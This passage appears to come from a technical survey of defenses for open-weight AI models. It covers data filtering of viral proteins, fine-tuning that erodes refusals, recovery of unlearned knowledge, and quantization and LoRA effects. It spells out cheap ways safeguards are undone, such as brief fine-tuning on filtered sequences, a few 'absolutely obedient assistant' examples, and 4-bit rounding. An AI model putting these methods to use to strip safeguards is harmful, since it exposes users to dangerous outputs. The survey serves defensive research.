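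Even developers with an interest in the answer have not settled whether hazardous knowledge can be separated more cleanly from other knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It describes using data curation or post-training to reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge as "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company based its decision to release the models on other evidence, including a fine-tuning study meant to bring out their worst capabilities, and concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the possibility that some dual-use abilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate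 them cleanly.

### Protein models without viruses

Protein language models offer a clearer test of leaving data out, because a protein's origin is easier to label than a document's subject. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids in a sequence, much as a language model predicts words. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, which can help with developing vaccines but also with making a virus more dangerous.

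*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and research groups. The researchers applied different filters to the training data for models of the widely used ESM-2 design, which they trained at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. Narrower filters removed only the viral proteins, only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi), or only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which make up 0.11% of the entries.

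Filtering reduced the gains from scaling on viral proteins but not on other proteins. The experimenters tested how well each model ranked mutations by their measured effects, scoring it with a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scaling up from the smallest model to the largest improved the score on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. The largest filtered model was also slightly better than the unfiltered one at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

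The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the average mutation score across all 31 viral datasets by 0.124. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. On this test, filtering made the model much less useful to an HIV researcher while giving almost no protection against misuse involving influenza.

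Broader filters also had diminishing returns. In the models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the one limited to human viruses, but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Each filter mostly harmed performance on the families it removed. A developer could therefore use a narrower filter to keep the model useful to people who study plant viruses or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and still get much of the effect, although the advantage of the broader filters grew with model size.

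Fine-tuning on the missing sequences undid all of this. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours to recover fully on one H100 processor, which cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less, and the two smallest had recovered by the first evaluation. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But the trend is uncertain, because the share of pretraining data needed for recovery grew with model size in the protein models but shrank in the language models that Rathi and Radford studied.

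Filters for genome models have a related weakness. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that models can quickly regain some excluded knowledge by generalizing between species of the same genus. To prevent this, a developer would also have to filter out harmless relatives of a dangerous virus, which would remove knowledge that other researchers need.

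### What a virologist has to do

The protein study also measured how filtering affects users who fine-tune a model for a task. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations, either in both viral and non-viral proteins or in non-viral proteins alone. They did the same with a filtered model that had first recovered by training on the missing viral sequences. The table compares each model's performance on viral datasets with that of an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

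| Starting model | Fine-tuned on viral and non-viral data | Fine-tuned on non-viral data only |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.063 lower | 0.091 lower |
| Filtered, then trained on the missing sequences | within 0.001 | within 0.003 |

A virologist who fine-tunes the filtered model in the usual way gets a worse result than with an unfiltered model. To match the unfiltered model, the virologist can first train the filtered one on the missing viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues broke the safeguard with the same training, so no defense in the weights could block their run and allow the virologist's.

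Fine-tuning the filtered model on non-viral measurements alone also raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. This is useful to the virologist, but it means that benign training can weaken a filter's effect.

Eighty dollars is a trivial sum for a laboratory and the sequences are mostly public, so for protein models the extra training mostly takes skill and time. The training made the model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that loss was less than a tenth of the gap it closed on viral ones.

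The computing is also cheap for language models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Suitable text is harder to get, and a small hospital or a security team may find it no easier to assemble than an attacker would. If a developer filtered out cybersecurity text, people who defend computer networks would have the same problem, because finding a flaw to patch it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

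Adapters may make relearning easier. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model without data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, then taught it each subject with LoRA adapters. With about 40 million tokens per subject, this worked about as well as including the subject in pretraining, but an attack with half a million tokens recovered little of the missing knowledge from a filtered model. That difference favors institutions with large archives over a lone attacker with a few papers, although the experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do a virologist's work.

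A filtered model can still use papers pasted into the prompt, so some users don't need to train it, but attackers can paste in papers too. *Deep Ignorance* found that adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using this material, which would presumably also hinder a biologist who wants a summary of a paper.

As with other defenses, one shared copy of a model that has been taught the missing knowledge is enough to undo the protection. A university that trains a filtered model on virology may well publish the result for good reasons.

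### Deciding before pretraining

A data filter has to be ready before pretraining starts, or soon after, whereas most other defenses can be added to a finished model in hours or days. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. A developer who later discovers that the filter missed a dangerous subject, or removed too much chemistry, has to pretrain again or use a post-training method instead. Companies that adapt someone else's open model cannot filter its pretraining data.

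Filtering also provides only part of the protection developers want. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. A developer who also wants refusals that survive fine-tuning would have to add another defense and accept its effect on the model's adaptability.

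Finally, each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants a public version without virology and another for vetted laboratories has to pretrain two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. Roland and colleagues propose a cheaper method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training on virology data always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Deleting those modules afterward removes most of the model's virology ability. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering.

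An open-weight developer could publish the shared weights and give the virology module only to laboratories that need it. Those laboratories would have the virology capability without further training, and everyone else would have a model much like one trained on filtered data. But the module can be copied, and a single leaked copy would let anyone with the public weights restore the capability.

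## How ordinary fine-tuning wears safeguards away

A user can also have the opposite problem, where the model learns the new task but loses its safeguard. This can happen without an attack, and the user may not notice. A defense that doesn't interfere with benign fine-tuning is worth much less if that fine-tuning removes the safeguard.

### The first clear demonstration

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instruction data, Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass with Meta's recommended settings and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 5.

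| Training data | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% | not applicable | not applicable |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. After five passes over 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 80% of harmful requests. Still, a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor is unlikely to accept one that gives such answers to one harmful request in six.

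A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally increased the damage to safeguards, but extra passes over the data did not always do so. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than refusals on other subjects. A user who tests a fine-tuned model with a few questions about violence could therefore miss most of the damage.

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data can help, but it did not fully restore GPT-3.5's safeguards. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the model's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

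### The same loss in newer models

Newer models also lose refusals this way, though how much depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

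Training on general instructions caused nearly all of these losses. Each of the seven main models went through three LoRA runs per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18, and a set of programming requests in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and GSM8K's math problems did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. The choice of data therefore helps predict the risk, but not with certainty.

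The size of the loss also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after the LoRA runs that weakened it. For Qwen3-32B, compliance rose from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Repeating the same run with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26, so each retrained copy needs its own test, even if the recipe is the same.

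*HyperSafe* (2026) reports a similar increase. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases for instruction-following and commonsense data.

Many tests of alignment-stage defenses used GSM8K or SST-2 as the benign task, but these results suggest that such narrow tasks are the least likely to weaken refusals. A defense that preserves refusals after training on SST-2's movie reviews may not preserve them when a user trains a general assistant.

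### Why refusals disappear

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards, but did not test them. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless.

A fine-tuned model can comply with harmful requests even when its hidden states still distinguish them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested for this distinction with probes, simple linear classifiers that read those states. They fitted the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. That model still had the information needed to recognize a harmful request, but may have forgotten how to use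 it.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, where the hidden states for harmful requests had moved toward those for harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the probe's separation between the two classes was a median of 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the others. Across all 138 versions, those with less separation tended to comply more (a rank correlation of −0.87).

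The correlation does not establish that this change causes the loss, and fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. A probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse there. Guo and colleagues provide better causal evidence. They copied internal states between a safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version at the point where the answer starts, and found that the states in the final layers largely determined whether the model refused or complied. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger.

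This fits the explanation that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of the answer, since the rest tends to continue from them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused a request for help robbing a bank after training on GSM8K, but answered it with a numbered plan after training on Alpaca. However, forcing a refusal-style opening only halved the unsafe answers in the experiment by Guo and colleagues described earlier, so the opening cannot be the whole explanation.

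Another explanation is that instruction data teaches the model to comply with everything. Alpaca and Dolly pair almost every request with a direct answer and contain very few refusals. Qi and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by writing ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. After fine-tuning on them, the share of answers rated most harmful rose from zero to as much as 72.1% for Llama-2 and 87.3% for GPT-3.5.

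*DataShield* (2026) scores each benign example by how far it pushes the model's internal states in the direction associated with compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples broke refusals, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones left the models safer than the originals on several tests. Selecting examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful examples had worked less reliably, which suggests that the push toward compliance is closer to the real cause. This is compatible with the first-token explanation, because the start of an answer determines whether the model goes on to comply.

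### How suppressed knowledge comes back

Knowledge restriction can fail in a similar way. A model trained to unlearn something can recover that knowledge when it is fine-tuned on harmless text that does not contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this benign relearning.

Researchers applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, using WMDP's restricted biology and cybersecurity texts. They then fine-tuned it on general background material that GPT had written from public articles. Before fine-tuning, they checked that none of it answered any test question. A language model graded the answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

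| Unlearning method, applied with LoRA | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After benign relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO (negative preference optimization) | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Similarly, a model that had unlearned a copyrighted passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced much more of it after training on general facts about the characters.

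A toy experiment suggests why fine-tuning can undo unlearning. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then made it unlearn them. Further training on text that ended at "Anthony" made the model more likely to produce "Mark" next, although "Mark" was not in the new text. The longest run of this training recovered the pair in every test when it had occurred seven times in each list, but no run recovered it when it had occurred only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the association between them in place.

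This implies that users who work close to the restricted subject face the greatest risk, because their data has the strongest associations with it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes the importance of subject matter, noting that an earlier benchmark gave the more closely related datasets more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. For Harry Potter, even placeholder text in mock Latin restored the unlearned knowledge about as well as text about the characters.

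They then compared training on the same subject with training on the same sentence form, using a model that had unlearned the names of invented authors. Training on questions about those authors' birthplaces or occupations brought back few names, while training on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same wording brought back many more. They argue that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrasing of the answer, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself much less. Training on the same phrasing restores that phrasing, and the name comes back too.

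This suggests a remedy that does not restrict what users can do. When the experimenters paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 or more unlearning steps. The model's average score on the authors it was supposed to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

The evidence on sentence form comes mainly from short, repetitive questions about made-up people, and real biology papers are much more varied. In the WMDP comparison, the text closest in subject was also closest in form, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered. Either way, avoiding the restricted subject does not guarantee a benign user that the restriction will last.

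### Unlearning that survives unrelated training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, designed a method for this problem called ILU (invariant LLM unlearning). They are a different team from the one behind SEAM. ILU adds a penalty to an existing unlearning objective $L_u$:

$$L_u(\theta) + \lambda\left\lVert \nabla_w\, L_D(w\circ\theta)\big|_{w=1}\right\rVert^2.$$

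$L_D$ is the loss on an ordinary fine-tuning dataset, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's output, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how much that loss would change if the multiplier changed slightly. Keeping it near zero is meant to leave the unlearned model needing little further change for ordinary tasks, so that later training is less likely to undo the unlearning. A condition on a single multiplier cannot prevent billions of weights from changing, so the case for ILU depends on its experiments.

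These experiments are unusually informative because they measure both the safeguard and performance on the new task. The experimenters used only GSM8K for the penalty, then fine-tuned the models separately on six tasks: GSM8K, news classification, movie reviews and three tests of language understanding. Hazardous accuracy below is the share of WMDP biology questions answered correctly, so lower is better. The fine-tuning figure is an average across the six tasks and three points during training.

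| Model and method | Hazardous accuracy, before | Hazardous accuracy, during fine-tuning | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 64% | 63% | 82.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32% | 58% | 82.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 72% | 71% | 89.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | 27% | 39% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR | 28% | 30% | 92.1% |
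| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO with ILU | 27% | 30% | 91.8% |

The Llama averages for new tasks exclude GSM8K. The paper reports 0.75% accuracy on it for the undefended model, which looks like an error because the other models score about 56%.

RMU alone lost most of its effect during training on tasks unrelated to biology. Adding ILU preserved nearly all of it, and the model learned the new tasks about as well as the undefended model. TAR did equally well here, which is better evidence of its adaptability than the economics test, but it took 63 times as long to train as ILU.

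The direction of the weight changes helps explain the difference. After NPO alone, fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two sets of changes. With ILU, the two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09, so fine-tuning did little to reverse the unlearning.

Even before fine-tuning, unlearning lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.4% to 57.7% with ILU and 58.6% with TAR. The experimenters trained each model until its accuracy leveled off, so the final scores would not show whether a model learned more slowly. However, ILU's accuracy was generally at least as good as that of RMU and NPO throughout training. The six tasks include no biology, so the results don't show how well fine-tuning would work for a biologist.

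### Whether protected models keep their refusals

The evidence for refusals is weaker. The TAMPERBENCH suite includes two benign tests that train a model on 1,350 passages from a collection of books, one using full fine-tuning and the other LoRA. In these tests, Hossain and colleagues found an average StrongREJECT harmfulness score of 0.35 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for a version with CRL (contrastive representation learning). CRL groups a model's internal states on harmful prompts together, so that the model has trouble writing detailed answers to them. After malicious fine-tuning, the two models had the same average score.

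A typical user would probably see lower scores than these. For each test, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings, including prompt format and learning rates up to $10^{-3}$, and kept the most harmful result that did not lower general capability by more than 10%. The scores estimate how badly a benign run could weaken safeguards, but not how often that happens. Training on passages from books teaches no particular task, so the test provides little evidence about adaptability.

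RSN-Tune, a defense designed specifically to withstand benign fine-tuning, did worse. It finds neurons that respond consistently to harmful requests, excludes those that matter for general tasks, and trains the model to refuse by updating only the remaining neurons. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that their version reduced the loss of refusals, and the original code didn't help in their tests either.

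A cooperative user can also repair the model's safeguards after fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* adds a small network that works while the fine-tuned model is running. The network reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 1% on all 12 test datasets and kept accuracy on the user's task within one percentage point. However, someone who wants harmful answers can leave the network out.

### Four possible outcomes

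The table below shows whether benign fine-tuning taught the task and whether it removed the safeguard. Where a study made the comparison, a task counts as learned if accuracy came within about two points of an undefended model's. A knowledge restriction counts as lost if accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions rose by more than five points.

| | Safeguard kept | Safeguard lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Task learned** | ILU and TAR on the tasks above; LoRA models repaired with HyperSafe; SEAM trained on suspicious-looking harmless prompts | RMU alone on Zephyr-7B; NPO alone on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; LoRA models before repair with HyperSafe |
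| **Task not learned** | Expected with SpecDef, which makes training diverge | No measured example |

A developer wants every run to end in the upper left. The upper right is the hardest outcome to notice, because the user confirms that the model can do the new task and then deploys it. A run in the lower left wastes the user's time but does no other harm.

Several results provide only half of the information needed to place them in the table. The refusal rates from Qi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues show whether the safeguard survived, but not how well the model learned its task. For Vaccine and Booster, the accuracy figures after wholly benign training measure task learning without showing whether the safeguard survived. TAR's economics test belongs in the left column, but its row is uncertain because there is no undefended model for comparison.

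### Why innocent training is easier to withstand

In the designer's problem, the set of attacks $A$ includes the benign runs $B$. For any protected model $\theta$, it follows that

$$\min_{b\in B} S(b(\theta)) \ \ge\ \min_{a\in A} S(a(\theta)).$$

The worst benign run can therefore do no more damage than the worst attack. This limit alone gives little protection, because a benign run can still do serious damage. He et al. found 100 harmless examples that did as much damage as openly harmful ones, and an attacker could deliberately search for such examples.

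But benign users do not look for them. Their training damages the safeguard only as a side effect, and they stop when the task works. A developer worried about accidents can therefore aim for a high average of $S$ over the runs people carry out, instead of a high minimum over every possible run. ILU's results show the difference. RMU with ILU held hazardous accuracy to 35% during ordinary fine-tuning, but one pass over 60 examples from the unlearned data raised it to 46%.

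Benign users can also help preserve the safeguard, since most of them would rather keep it. They can use the recommended learning rate, add refusals to their training data, remove examples that push strongly toward compliance, and test the finished model. A developer could publish training software that does these things by default. None of this would stop an attacker, who would skip these steps.

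Protecting safeguards from accidental removal is useful even if every determined attack succeeds. Most people who talk to a fine-tuned chatbot have no access to its weights. If its refusals have worn away, any of them, including children using a school's tutoring chatbot, can get harmful answers just by asking.

Safeguards that restrict knowledge can meet this easier goal only when the user's subject is far from the restricted one. When a virologist fine-tunes the model, learning the task may involve recovering some of the suppressed knowledge, and a safeguard that survives the training may prevent the model from learning it.

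## Quantization, LoRA adapters and model merging

Many users shrink a model to fit their hardware, load an adapter that someone else made, or average several models together, but never run a long fine-tuning job of their own. A defense can fail these users if it stops one of these operations from working, or if the operation works but removes the safeguard.

### How rounding can erase a protective change

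Quantization stores each weight as the nearest of a few allowed values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, uses the rule

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum covers a block of weights that share the same step size $\Delta$.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. The step is then 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning lowers one of the other weights from 0.32 to 0.29, quantization has the following effect:

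| Precision | Original weight | Weight after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 8 bits | 0.31875 | 0.2875 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At 8 bits the change survives almost intact. At 4 bits both weights round to the same value and the change is gone.

### Unlearned text that returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that this can happen to a whole model. They took models that other researchers had fine-tuned on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and made them unlearn part of that text. They used either gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text, or NPO. They tested each method alone and with one of two retain losses. One continued ordinary training on permitted text, and the other, called KL, penalized departures from the original model's predictions.

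The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL retain loss | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
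| NPO, KL retain loss | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Across both datasets, models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Results at 8 bits were similar to those at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more advanced 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values, restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding.

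Quantization worked normally on these models. Before unlearning, the Harry Potter model scored 66.9 on questions about permitted material, and 4-bit quantization lowered this to 50.5. The four unlearned models in the table scored between 50.4 and 53.2 at 4 bits, and three of them scored higher than at full precision. A user would see a smaller model that answers ordinary questions well and would have no sign that the safeguard was gone.

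Unlearning by gradient ascent without a retain loss survived 4-bit quantization, but only because it had ruined the model, which also scored zero on the permitted material.

The last row of the table suggests that data filtering would remain effective after quantization. A model that had never seen the novels was no better at reproducing them after quantization, since rounding the weights cannot restore knowledge the model never learned. The comparison involves fine-tuning on novels rather than pretraining on biology, but the same reasoning should apply to both.

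Zhang and colleagues also tested RMU, a standard method for restricting hazardous knowledge. At full precision, it left the Harry Potter model unable to answer questions about permitted material. Quantizing the model to 4 bits reversed both this damage and the intended unlearning. The score on permitted material rose from 0 to 41.8, and the score for reproducing the novels rose from 14.2 to 50.5.

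In another experiment, they trained a model to answer "I do not know" to questions about certain famous people. Its score on those questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7 after this training, then rose to 47.3 when the model was quantized to 4 bits. This test is their closest to refusal training, and it suggests that quantization can also weaken learned refusals. However, the model was withholding facts about celebrities, and a commercial model's refusals come from much more extensive training.

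### Why the safeguard is more fragile than the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that quantization can restore unlearned knowledge because unlearning changes the weights only slightly. Unlearning typically uses a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or less, at most a tenth of the rates developers use to train models, and the retain loss further discourages large changes. Quantization may therefore round the original and unlearned models to nearly the same weights.

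That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose the weights are spread evenly within their rounding intervals, and unlearning moves each of them by 3% of a step. About 97% of the weights will round to the same value as before, but the other 3% will jump by a full step, so the average change is still 3% of a step. Rounding therefore preserves the protective change on average, but it adds an error to every weight, typically about 0.29 of a step, or roughly ten times the size of the protective change. Whether the safeguard survives depends on how robust it is to this noise.

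Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, a different team from those behind SEAM and ILU, offer an explanation that fits this better. If rounding changes the weights by $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by approximately

$$g^\top\varepsilon + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. On the news articles, they found that the loss that governs forgetting had much sharper curvature around the unlearned model than the loss on permitted text. The same rounding error can therefore undo the forgetting while barely affecting other abilities.

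### What it costs to survive rounding

One remedy is to make the protective change larger. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, does this by unlearning at a higher learning rate, but it updates only the parts of the model whose gradients on the unwanted text are largest. The table shows their Harry Potter results at 4 bits, averaged over the four methods with a retain loss.

| Unlearning | Reproduction of the novels | Knowledge of permitted material |
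|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| With SURE | 8.1 | 40.0 |

SURE preserves most of the forgetting but loses almost 12 points on permitted knowledge. The SURE models were already weaker at full precision, and the one that combined SURE with gradient ascent and the ordinary retain loss scored close to zero on tests of truthfulness and factual recall. Quantization did not cause the weakness, since it lowered the SURE models' scores by only about 8 points, compared with 16 for the model before unlearning.

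Wang and colleagues reduce the curvature instead. They find the weights where the forgetting loss is sharp relative to the loss on permitted text. During unlearning, they round the rows containing those weights, so that the model learns to forget despite the rounding. They also freeze the layers that matter most for permitted knowledge. On the news articles at 4 bits, averaged over the same four methods, their models scored 31.2 on the material to be forgotten and 35.1 on permitted material, compared with 33.6 and 31.8 for SURE.

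This is an improvement in both respects. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model never trained on the unwanted articles scored 46.5 on permitted material at 4 bits, about 11 points higher than the model whose unlearning survived rounding.

Other unlearning methods may hold up better under quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit quantization, memorization scores for its method, MASC, rose by less than 10 points on the news articles and fell slightly on the novels. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confines the unlearning to a LoRA adapter, after finding that most models unlearned by full fine-tuning degrade badly at 4 bits.

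All these experiments use copyrighted text or facts about people. Judging by their results, a restriction on hazardous biology would probably weaken under rounding too, but a developer would have to run a test such as WMDP on the 4-bit copy to find out.

### Tamper-resistance defenses at low precision

There is much less evidence about defenses built to resist fine-tuning. The published attacks on TAR all involve training, so they do not show how rounding affects it. TAR trains for 750 rounds at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, which probably moves the weights further than ordinary unlearning does. But it trains the model to withstand weight changes in the direction of simulated attacks, and rounding errors point in almost every direction.

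Booster flattens the harmful loss along the direction an attacker would first move the weights, so a small change to the weights should not make harmful answers much more likely. LoX pushes the weights further along the directions of safety training, so rounding them should be less likely to remove the safeguard. Neither prediction appears to have been tested.

Some defenses make low precision unusable because the rounding step size is proportional to the largest weight in the block. If a defense raises that weight from 0.8 to 800, the 4-bit step grows from 0.1 to 100, and every ordinary weight in the block rounds to zero. This helps explain why quantization ruined models with spectral deformation.

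### Training only a low-rank part

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $s$ is a scaling factor. The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning.

An adapter also moves the model in a different direction. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, one step of plain gradient descent changes the matrix by

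$$-\eta\, s^2\, G A^\top A$$

instead of $-\eta G$. Multiplying by $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the $r$ input directions that $A$ covers. On average this is a share of $r/4096$ of the gradient's squared length, or 0.4% at rank 16. Later steps also train $A$, so the adapter can turn toward more useful directions, but its total change can never exceed rank $r$.

A defense tuned against full fine-tuning prepares the model for changes that an adapter does not make. Harmful training with an adapter may reach weight settings that the simulated attacks never reached. Benign training may also need to change the protected weights in more directions than the adapter allows.

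TAR may have resisted adapter attacks unevenly because it simulated only full fine-tuning, while two of the 26 test attacks on the biosecurity version trained rank-16 adapters. Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding the missing attacks to the simulation would help. AntiDote takes roughly that approach by training against generated LoRA patches.

The adapter attacks on TAR were probably also mild. They ran for 500 steps at learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$, the same rates as the full fine-tuning attacks. When Rosati and colleagues trained adapters on an undefended 20-billion-parameter model, they needed 580 steps at $10^{-4}$ and 193 steps at $10^{-3}$ to reach their target for harmful answers. The models and tasks differ, but an adapter trained at the rates used against TAR would normally learn slowly even without a defense.

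How well benign users can train adapters on a protected model seems to depend on the defense. Models protected with Vaccine, Booster or CTRAP learned simple tasks with adapters about as well as undefended models did, but models protected with PATCHER learned much less math with an adapter than with full fine-tuning.

### Adapters on a quantized model

People with a single graphics card often use QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model:

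$$W = Q(W_0) + s\,BA.$$

If 4-bit quantization restores knowledge that a model had unlearned, that knowledge is back before fine-tuning begins. A safety test of the full-precision download would not reveal it, and the user may then blame the training data for a change that quantization caused.

A defense could also make QLoRA training less stable if it leaves a few very large weights. These could make the quantized base inaccurate, so that the adapter has to use its limited capacity to correct the errors. Benign QLoRA remains untested on models protected by TAR, Booster or SEAM, although QLoRA is one of the cheapest ways for a small company to adapt a large model.

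### Adapters made for the undefended model

A developer who adds a defense to an existing model also has to consider the adapters that people have already made for it. Suppose the defense changes the undefended weights $\theta_0$ by $P$, and an old adapter changes them by $D$. To second order, the adapter's effect on the benign loss differs between the protected and undefended models by

$$P^\top H_B D,$$

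where $H_B$ is the Hessian of the benign loss. The adapter should keep working if the protective change is small, or if the two changes affect unrelated parts of the model's behavior. This puts developers in a difficult position, because a small protective change is also the kind that rounding is most likely to undo.

Spectral deformation is a special case, since it leaves the model's output unchanged but rewrites the matrix and adds a layer that compensates. If $U$ holds the matrix's output directions and $T$ holds the multipliers, adding an old adapter to the rewritten matrix gives, after the added layer,

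$$W_0 + U T^{-1} U^\top BA.$$

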